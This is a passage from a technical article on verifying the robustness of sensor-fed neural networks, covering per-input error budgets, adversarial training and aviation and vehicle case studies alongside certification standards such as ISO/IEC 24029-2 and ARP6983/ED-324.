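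A wide interval can still be useless for an ordinary sensor if the reading is near one end. In Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's worked example, the inputs range from −1 to 1 and the first input reads 0.075. The final box lets that input vary from 0.065 to 0.878, a width of 0.81, but the downward tolerance is only 0.01. The box doesn't cover a sensor that can be off by 0.02 in either direction, even though that error is just 1% of the range. A box with more room below the reading may exist, but the search wasn't designed to favor one.

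Asymmetric tolerances are valuable when the sensor's error is also one-sided. Suppose the score difference in the three-sensor example falls when the true distance is shorter than the reading and rises when it is longer. The network then tolerates any underestimate of the distance. A range finder that only underestimates would need no share of the margin, while one that only overestimates would need as much as a sensor that errs in both directions. Grese and Pasareanu recommend testing the two directions separately because a large difference between them can also reveal a bias in the network.

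### Why the largest region is the wrong aim for sensors

In the three-sensor example, the box with the largest volume has a simple form. The condition is that Σ w_i ε_i stays within the margin, and the product of the radii is largest when every input uses an equal share of it. This gives the same radii as the earlier example in which an engineer derived them from the margin, and they fail for the same reason:

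| Box | Distance | Speed | Bearing | Volume relative to the budget | Covers the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor budget | 10 m | 2.5 m/s | 0.5° | 1 | Yes |
| Budget × 1.29 | 12.9 m | 3.2 m/s | 0.65° | 2.1 | Yes |
| Largest volume | 13.3 m | 1.67 m/s | 6.7° | 11.9 | No |

The third box has more than five times the volume of the second, but it leaves out speed errors between 1.67 and 2.5 m/s, which the sensor can make. Most of its extra volume consists of bearing errors that the sensor can't make. Someone who looked only at this box might reject an adequate speed sensor.

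Volume does have one advantage over a uniform radius, because changing metres to kilometres multiplies the volume of every box by the same factor and so doesn't change which box is largest. The same change of units can change which box has the largest sum of widths. With distance in metres, the largest sum comes from giving the whole margin to distance, with a radius of 40 m for distance and zero for the other two inputs. With distance in kilometres, it comes from giving the whole margin to bearing.

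An engineer can fix the volume search by requiring each radius to be at least the sensor's error bound. The largest box is then 10 m, 2.5 m/s and 5°. This box covers the error budget, but all the spare margin goes to bearing, which needs it least. The factor t is usually the better summary because it spreads the spare margin in proportion to the sensors' actual errors. The largest region remains useful for studying the shape of a network's decision boundary and seeing which inputs matter, which was Liu and colleagues' main aim.

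### Turning tolerance into a sensor requirement

If t is below 1, at least one sensor isn't accurate enough for the network. The interface Cheng and colleagues proposed between sensors and network then becomes a requirement for the sensor team.

For the three-sensor network, the interface could be a single inequality:

0.05 ε_distance + 0.4 ε_speed + 0.1 ε_bearing < 2.0

This is more helpful than a fixed list of radii because it lets the sensor team trade one error against another. In the earlier case, where the distance sensor is only accurate to 20 m, the total is 2.05, so the property fails and t is 0.98. The team can fix this with a distance sensor accurate to slightly under 19 m or a speed sensor accurate to slightly under 2.4 m/s. A better bearing sensor would not be enough, because even a perfect one would only bring the total down to 2.0, and the label is safe only when the total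 is below 2.0.

For a real network, the verifier's linear bound provides similar coefficients. Multiplying each coefficient by the sensor's error bound shows roughly how much of the margin that sensor uses, and the sensor with the largest product is the natural one to improve first. The coefficients change when the error bounds change, so the engineer has to rerun the verifier with the new sensor's specification. Instead of a new sensor, more frequent calibration may be enough if most of the error is drift, and averaging several readings may be enough if most of it is noise.

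Cheng and colleagues compute a bound for all possible data points that the network classifies with a chosen level of confidence, instead of just one. They search over these points for the smallest total perturbation that breaks the guarantee, which they call maximum resilience. This bound applies even to readings that nobody has recorded yet, as a sensor requirement should.

The guarantee is limited in two ways. First, it covers only data points where the winning label's probability is at least α times that of every other label. In a test on a small simulated agent with nine distance sensors and 15 hidden neurons, raising α from 1.1 to 1.7 increased the bound from 0.15 to 1.27 for the same network, because the higher α excludes data points where the network was less confident. Second, the experiments only required the original label to stay among the two most probable, so the winning label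 could change within the bound. A sensor requirement would normally need the winning label to stay the same.

The calculation was also slow for larger networks, taking 37 minutes on 360 parallel threads for a simulated highway controller with 60 inputs and 70 hidden neurons, even though α was 2.27. To adapt the method to sensors with different error budgets, an engineer could minimise the scale factor t instead of the total perturbation, which a mixed-integer solver can do just as well. The result would be a single t that holds for every sufficiently confident data point.

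### Retraining with unequal budgets

When better sensors are too expensive or don't exist, the alternative is to change the network. Adversarial training looks for the most harmful perturbation of each training example and trains the network to give the right answer on the perturbed example. With a separate error budget for each input, the perturbed example is x̂ + ε ⊙ v, and the search adjusts v while keeping each entry between −1 and 1.

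Each input's step size needs to scale with its radius. If every input moved by 0.1 of its unit per step, bearing would reach its limit of 0.5° after five steps, but distance would need 100 steps to reach 10 m. A 20-step search, as Liu and colleagues used, would train the network against distance errors of at most 2 m. Moving each input by a fixed fraction of its radius avoids this. Dividing all the inputs by their radii beforehand has the same effect and works with standard software.

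Ideally, the network learns to rely less on inaccurate sensors and more on accurate ones. Suppose retraining changes the weights in the three-sensor example from 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.04, 0.35 and 0.15, and reduces the margin from 2.0 to 1.9. With the 20 m distance sensor, the largest fall is then 0.8 + 0.875 + 0.075 = 1.75, so the property holds with t = 1.09 using the same sensors.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, adversarial training on digits raised the provable uniform radius from 0.0295 to 0.0692 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On house numbers, the radius grew by a similar factor, but accuracy fell by six points. Training used the same radius for every pixel, yet the unequal radii grew much more than the uniform one. On digits, the average unequal radius became 4.8 times as large, compared with 2.3 times for the uniform radius. Much of the added tolerance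 therefore went to pixels that were not limiting the uniform radius. Training with radii proportional to the sensors' error budgets should direct more of it to the inputs that have too little, though these experiments didn't test that.

Erdemir and colleagues trained a network with unequal perturbations in the spam experiment described earlier. The network also improved modestly within the uniform ball, which is encouraging because it hadn't trained on a set of that shape. But changing the perturbation set had a larger effect than retraining, so comparisons of networks before and after training need to use the same radii.

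Adversarial training does not prove that a network is robust, so the engineer has to verify the new network from scratch. Another approach is to train on the verifier's bounds, so that the network learns weights that make the proof easy. Interval propagation is fast enough for this, as Liu and colleagues point out, and it can use a different radius for each input without any changes. But its bounds are loose, so the network may lose accuracy by being trained to meet conditions that are stricter than necessary.

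A simpler variant uses counterexamples from failed proofs. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding the minimally perturbed ones that their solver finds to the training data. For a network with sensor inputs, only counterexamples within the sensors' error budgets are useful, because the others involve errors that can't happen. Someone also has to check that the original label is still correct for each counterexample before adding it.

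### When neither remedy is enough

Sometimes the correct answer changes within the sensor's margin of error. Suppose a car should brake for any obstacle closer than 50 m, and its range finder is accurate to within 10 m. At a reading of 55 m, the true distance could be 45 m, where the car should brake, or 65 m, where it needn't. A network that gave the same label throughout this interval would be wrong somewhere in it, so retraining for robustness here would only teach it to make mistakes. A better sensor would narrow the uncertain zone but not remove it.

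When the tolerable error is too small, the solution is to certify that the network meets the safety requirement, instead of certifying that its label stays the same. The dangerous mistake is failing to brake when the obstacle is closer than 50 m. With an error of up to 10 m, the reading for such an obstacle is always below 60 m, so it is enough to prove that the network brakes at every reading below 60 m. The car will sometimes brake unnecessarily. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often it happens and who is driving behind, which no verifier can determine.

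Another option is to use the network only where its tolerance is large enough. Grese and Pasareanu describe grouping training data into clusters with the same label, proving that the label holds throughout a region around each cluster's centre, and checking inputs against these regions while the system runs. Because the true value might be outside a region even when the reading is inside, the software should accept a reading only if the whole sensor budget around it fits in the region. If a region covers distances from 70 to 130 m and the sensor is accurate to 10 m, the software should accept readings from 80 to 120 m. Outside that range, the system has to rely on another region, a backup controller or the driver.

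## What has been certified in systems fed by sensors?

Researchers have certified networks that estimate the stress in an airframe, predict how long a bearing will last or steer a vehicle past obstacles. The studies described here set each input's radius to a percentage of its reading, tuned the radii in simulation or gave every normalised input the same radius. None took its radii from an instrument's specification.

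A verifier's certificate proves one property of one network around particular data points. In aviation, certification usually means that a regulator has approved a piece of equipment, and a verifier's certificate is at most part of the evidence for such an approval.

### Five per cent of every load

Maintenance schedules often assume that every aircraft in a fleet has sustained the same stress, so airlines replace some parts earlier than necessary. Simulations could calculate the actual stress on each aircraft, but they are too slow for routine use. Airbus is therefore developing neural networks that imitate the simulations. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) verifies early prototypes. Each prototype uses 216 normalised loads on the aircraft to predict 81 stresses in its structure.

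The property allows each load to change by 5% of its own magnitude:

|x_i − x̂_i| ≤ 0.05|x̂_i|

A predicted stress between −10 and 10 may change by up to 1, and a larger stress by up to 5%. These limits reflect the judgement of Airbus's structural experts, not how accurately the loads are measured.

Airbus engineers had previously checked stability by sampling random points around each data point, which is slow and incomplete with 216 inputs. The new procedure starts with an attack search. CROWN, the linear relaxation method described earlier, then tries to prove the property for the data points that survive the attack, and a mixed-integer solver handles the remainder. The table shows the results for 1,000 test points and two networks, one trained for two epochs (passes through the training data) and one for 500:

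| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples from the attack search | 442 | 448 |
| Proofs from CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Proofs from the exact solver | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three steps | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The two-epoch network was stable at 558 data points and unstable at the other 442, with none left undecided. The attack search found every counterexample, which saved most of the time on this network. Without it, the exact solver has to find the counterexamples itself, and the total time rises back to 267 seconds. On the 500-epoch network, the solver took 307 seconds on just 23 data points.

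The property behind the 44% failure rate is so strict that even a perfect model of the wing can fail it. Suppose lift contributes 30 to a stress in the wing and the weight of the fuel contributes −10, for a total of 20. If lift is 5% higher and the fuel 5% lighter, the stress rises by 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, which is 10%, or twice the limit. In a linear model, 5% changes in the loads are guaranteed to change the stress by no more than 5% only when all the loads push it in the same direction.

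The limit on how much an output may change also drops abruptly, from 1 at a stress of 10 to about 0.5 just above it. Ducoffe and colleagues found most counterexamples above 10 and suggest investigating looser limits. A data point also fails if just one of its 81 outputs changes too much, and some outputs were much easier to attack than others.

Like the earlier relative budgets, this one is zero when a normalised load is zero, which may correspond to an average load. It may also allow combinations of errors that cannot occur, because it treats the errors in all 216 loads as independent. If Airbus calculates the loads from a smaller number of flight measurements, their errors are related, and some of the 442 counterexamples may be impossible.

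In November 2024, *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) presented the same 5% rule for the error budget. Airbus's published verification code lets users define their own properties, so an engineer who knows the real errors in the loads could use those instead of the 5% rule.

### A few of a bearing's measurements

Collins Aerospace's networks for estimating the remaining life of a component, such as a bearing, have 400 to 800 inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the robustness properties in the neural network verification competition perturb only 2 to 16 of these inputs, by 5% to 40%, and the others have a radius of zero. The benchmark has kept these figures since *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022).

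Neither competition report names the sensors behind the perturbed inputs or specifies whether the percentages are of the reading or of the input's range. The exact limits for each problem are in the property files, which Collins published with the procedures that generate them (Kirov and Rollini, 2024, *Benchmark*).

The wide range of percentages makes sense for a competition, which needs both easy and hard problems. It isn't a realistic model of a bearing sensor, whose accuracy doesn't vary from 5% to 40%. These robustness properties also perturb too few inputs to cover persistent errors. If the network reads more than 16 consecutive values from each sensor, a bias throughout the window affects more inputs than any of the properties allows.

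The benchmark has two other kinds of property. Monotonicity properties cover shifts of 5% to 20% from a data point, all in the same direction. "If-then" properties require the estimated life to be in an expected range whenever the inputs are in given ranges. They don't need a radius, because they cover a whole region of operating conditions instead of the surroundings of one reading.

Collins would ideally prove stability across the whole input space. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) instead checked stability locally, around each point in a test dataset. They first used a fast method to compute bounds on the output, then searched for counterexamples by simulation. They left for future work the question of how well these local results approximate stability across the whole input space.

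The estimator was also the test case for ForMuLA, a joint project between Collins and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator. The project, which EASA reported on in April 2023, showed that verifiers can provide evidence about a network's stability and robustness for some of EASA's certification objectives. The estimator supports maintenance on the ground, so a wrong answer doesn't directly affect an aircraft in flight. EASA concluded that verifiers still needed to improve before they could handle networks with many inputs.

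### Speed errors in collision avoidance

The earlier ACAS Xu experiments either used the same radius for every input or set the radius to zero for some inputs. A more recent MathWorks example varies the speeds of the two aircraft and treats the distance and both angles as exact, which is roughly the reverse of the experiment that varied only distance and bearing.

The aircraft are 15,000 feet apart and will collide if neither changes course. The network advises a weak right turn. The question is whether this advice stays the same when both speeds vary by a percentage of their values:

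| Variation | Own speed (ft/s) | Other aircraft's speed (ft/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 926 to 983 | 1,019 to 1,082 | Proved by CROWN |
| 8% | 878 to 1,031 | 966 to 1,134 | Proved with tighter bounds |
| 25% | 716 to 1,193 | 788 to 1,200 | Counterexample found |

The "unproven" result at 8% in the previous section was due to loose bounds. CROWN could prove both halves of the box after it was cut in half along the other aircraft's speed. A refined version, α-CROWN, proved the whole box at once by adjusting its bounding lines to fit the problem.

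When variations of up to 25% were allowed, an attack search found a counterexample on its eighth attempt, with speeds of 1,169 ft/s (22% above the original) and 802 ft/s (24% below). The network therefore tolerates variations of 8% but not 24%. At the new speeds, it advises that there is no conflict, which MathWorks considers sensible because the other aircraft is now so slow that no manoeuvre is necessary. The certificate fails because the right advice has changed, and a network that kept advising a turn would be no safer.

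MathWorks then discusses a second data point, in which the other aircraft flies at 765 ft/s. That is 27% below the original speed, so the point is outside the 25% box and not a counterexample to the property. An automatic check that every input lies within its own radius would catch this kind of mistake.

As in the earlier experiments, the zero radii leave out real sensor errors, here in distance, bearing and heading.

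Verifiers have also checked collision avoidance networks for sensible behaviour across ranges of encounters. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes tests of a Boeing network with the verifier Marabou. When two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart, the network always turned away, as intended. But it did not always turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The network was part of a flight demonstration in which separate software checked its plans and could switch to a backup planner, which protects the aircraft even in unverified situations.

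### The action with the best worst case

Everett and colleagues use a verifier's bounds to make a vehicle's decisions, because the vehicle has to act even when its network isn't robust. Most verifiers only report that a decision could change, which doesn't help the vehicle choose an alternative.

Their method works with networks that estimate a value for each possible action, meaning the total future reward the vehicle can expect after taking it. Normally the vehicle picks the action with the highest value at the current reading. Everett and colleagues compute a lower bound on each action's value over the whole error budget and pick the action whose lower bound is highest. For example:

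| Action | Value at the reading | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Turn right | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The usual rule would go straight, but the robust rule turns right, because turning right is worth at least 0.5 wherever the obstacle actually is. The method also certifies that turning right is at most 0.4 worse than the best choice, because no action can be worth more than 0.9. All these values are the network's estimates, so the guarantee is meaningful only if they are accurate.

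Everett and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that moves at 1 m/s and chooses among 11 changes of heading while another agent crosses its path. The error budget was nonzero only for the other agent's two position coordinates, which had the same radius. The robot's goal, the sizes of both agents and the other agent's velocity were treated as exact. A real robot would often calculate that velocity from successive positions, so position errors would affect it too.

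As the radius increased, the robot had fewer collisions when an attacker or random noise disturbed the observed position. The average reward rose until the radius reached about 0.1 and fell sharply above 0.2. At 2.0, the robot was so cautious that it ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal, partly because extreme caution takes it into situations it never encountered in training, where its value estimates are unreliable. The certificate covers the choice at each step, but the reduction in collisions is a simulation result.

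The best radius against an attacker was close to the largest error the attacker could cause. For random noise, a radius below the noise limit worked better because the errors rarely reached that limit. Everett and colleagues recommend setting radii at two standard deviations for real sensors, but they varied the radii by hand in these experiments. They used different nonzero radii for two inputs, 0.1 for one position coordinate and 0.2 for the other, only to illustrate the bounds.

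The calculation was fast enough to run on every reading, taking 1.85 milliseconds on an ordinary processor compared with 0.30 milliseconds for the network alone. For radii below 0.1, a slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action more than 99% of the time, so the looser bounds were good enough for this network.

### Equal radii for unlike quantities

Everett and colleagues also ran tests on a classic control problem, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The network has four inputs: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The reward is the number of time steps the pole stays within 12° of vertical, up to 200.

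| Disturbance | Average reward with the usual rule |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Attacks of up to 0.075 | 105 |
| Random noise of up to 0.5 | 145 |

With a radius of 0.1, the robust rule restored the full reward of 200 under the attack. But all four inputs had the same radius despite their different units. If the angle is in radians, as is usual for this problem, an error of 0.075 is 4.3°, a large part of the 12° the pole can tilt before it counts as fallen. Noise of 0.5 is almost 29°, so an upright pole can appear to have fallen. If the position is in metres, the same numbers are errors of 7.5 cm and 50 cm. Real instruments are unlikely to have errors in these proportions, so the result demonstrates the decision rule but not tolerance of realistic sensor errors.

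Kessler and colleagues normalise all six inputs in their gliding-drone study, which avoids the mismatch of units, but they still give every input the same radius. A normalised radius of 0.01 corresponds to half a degree of pitch and 0.41 units of horizontal position. These figures come from the ranges in the training data, not from any sensor on the drone, which so far exists only in simulation.

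The controller's output shifts the drone's centre of mass, which makes it pitch up or down. The robustness property requires the output to stay within a tolerance of its original value. The study defines this tolerance as a constant divided by the radius, so a smaller radius comes with a looser tolerance. In the tests with a tolerance of 1 or more, every checked data point passed, which is unsurprising because the controller switches between pitching up and down at an output of only 0.187. The other tests are more informative:

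| Normalised radius | Output tolerance | Certified, normal training | Certified, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | Timed out | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Timed out | 13.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | Timed out | 0% |

Adversarial training helped modestly. With normal training and a tolerance of 0.1, more data points passed at the larger radius than at the smaller one. That is impossible if both tests used the same points, because a proof for the larger box also covers the smaller one. Timeouts may have left the two tests with different sets of points, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

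Kessler and colleagues also checked properties that need no radius because they cover the entire range of the training data. One requires the controller to pitch down whenever the drone is too far above its target path. They could prove this for the normally trained controller only when the drone was at least 46 units above the path, although the training flights covered just 41 units horizontally. Adversarial training reduced the threshold to 30 units, which is still too large to be useful.

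A separate analysis followed the drone's motion for 20 seconds. Its starting height could be anywhere between 1.43 and 4.29 units, and the other five quantities had exact starting values. The adversarially trained controller always ended within 2 units of the path, but the analysis could not show this for the normal one. Some calculations took more than eight hours, and allowing a range for more than one starting value made the set of possible positions grow uncontrollably. The analysis also assumed that the controller reads the drone's state exactly during the flight, so it does not cover sensor errors.

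### Sampled noise in automated parking

Some studies use a verifier without certifying any radius. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues studied a network that parks a simulated car. The network receives some signals from the car and 61 distances from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It uses the current lidar reading and the four before it, for a total of 305 lidar inputs. It controls the throttle, brake, steering and reverse gear.

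The team chose three recorded situations where the car was close to other vehicles and defined two dangerous commands for each, such as accelerating hard to the left. Marabou confirmed that the network gave none of these commands at the recorded readings. The team then added random noise to the lidar inputs and ran Marabou on 1,000 noisy versions in each test. In one test, the network gave the dangerous command in 11% of the runs.

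Because every input is fixed, each Marabou run gives the same information as running the network once and checking the output. The noisy runs therefore test the network but don't prove it safe. If all 1,000 runs had been safe, the team could have concluded with 95% confidence only that the failure rate under that noise was below 0.3%. A certificate would require verifying ranges of inputs, which Bellotti and colleagues recommend for future work.

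The noise was also much larger than a working lidar would produce. The network's inputs run from −1 to 1, and in some tests the noise had a standard deviation of 0.6 or more. If the lidar has a range of 50 m, 0.6 corresponds to 15 m. A lidar accurate to 3 cm would need a radius of only 0.0012, and robustness within that radius would be far easier to prove than the noise results suggest.

The car often stayed still when the noise was very strong, although nobody had trained it to. Bellotti and colleagues point out that a stationary car can safely ask the driver to take over. But the dangerous commands were most common at low and medium noise levels, which are closer to what real sensors produce.

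### Three terms with several meanings

An engineer who wants to use a certificate as evidence for a regulator faces a problem of vocabulary. The main documents define stability, robustness and sensitivity differently:

| Source | Stability | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | How far the output stays the same when inputs change | Keeping up performance under varying conditions | How far the output varies when inputs change |
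| EASA guidance | Consistent output near a data point, as one kind of robustness | Meeting performance targets in all foreseeable conditions | – |
| ARP6983/ED-324, as a 2023 draft | Response to perturbations around the training data | Response near the limits of the intended operating conditions | – |
| US regulator | – | – | Change in the output when an input is perturbed |

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is an international standard on using formal methods, such as verifiers, to assess neural networks. It requires developers to state a stability property if they want to prove that a network still performs well with noisy inputs. They can use the property to check whether the output changes by less than a threshold, or to find how large a region is stable. The previous sections covered the first with a fixed budget and the second with a search for the largest radii.

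The published standard also appears to contain a mistake. A note to its definition of sensitivity describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which contradicts the definition. The 2022 draft described the opposite, with a more sensitive network responding to informative changes. The intended distinction is reasonable, since a good network ignores noise but reacts to real changes. A radius from a sensor's specification helps to separate the two, because any change smaller than the sensor's error could be noise.

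The aviation documents divide the same ideas differently. In Cofer's summary of the 2023 draft standard, "stability" covers small perturbations and "robustness" covers unusual inputs at the edge of the operating conditions. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares EASA's approach with that of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). EASA includes both small perturbations and unusual inputs under robustness. In the draft's terms, a verifier's "robustness certificate" is therefore evidence of stability, and would not show how the network behaves at the limits of its operating range.

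Control engineers use "stability" in another sense, to mean that a system settles after a disturbance. A network can be stable in the ISO/IEC sense at every data point and still make a vehicle oscillate. The safest way to avoid confusion is to state the full property, including the set of allowed inputs and the permitted change in the output.

### Who chooses the radii?

None of these organisations gives a formula for the radii in the material discussed here. ISO/IEC recommends that a robustness specification set bounds on whatever can vary. It gives the example of rotating an image of a car by up to 5 degrees, but does not derive that angle. EASA's report on the Collins project deliberately avoids recommending particular methods or tools.

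Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the FAA expects applicants to define their own sensitivity requirements and then provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. Under EASA's guidance, applicants likewise choose suitable performance measures. In both cases, the company seeking approval must justify the radius.

Setting one radius for all cases would make little sense, but a standard could require a written source for each radius. Neither Cofer's outline of ARP6983/ED-324 nor Bezzecchi and colleagues' description of it includes such a requirement.

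ARP6983/ED-324 is a joint project of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry. It is meant to give regulators in Europe and the United States a common basis for approving machine learning in aircraft, and it has taken longer than planned:

- A draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025).
- In the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication.
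- EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The standard's first edition will not cover the most critical equipment. Aviation authorities assign each function a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effects would be minor. A further level covers failures that don't affect safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that this edition will apply only to levels C and D. EASA also plans to start with applications below levels A and B.

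In 2023, Cofer was more optimistic about networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs. Cofer thought such a network could qualify even at level A if its developers followed a rigorous process and justified the claim that it had no unintended behaviour, for instance with a verifier, but that networks that read images could not yet qualify. The distinction favours sensor-fed networks, whose inputs have known units and limits.

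Rules for controllers may come later than rules for estimators. EASA's initial guidance focuses on networks trained on labelled examples before deployment, but the robot, the parking agent and the Boeing network learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). EUROCAE has scheduled a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

The FAA and Collins have agreed on how to show that one small network complies with existing rules. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who makes the decision. It is at level D, the lowest of the four. Collins's initial submission described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues don't mention a robustness certificate among the evidence.
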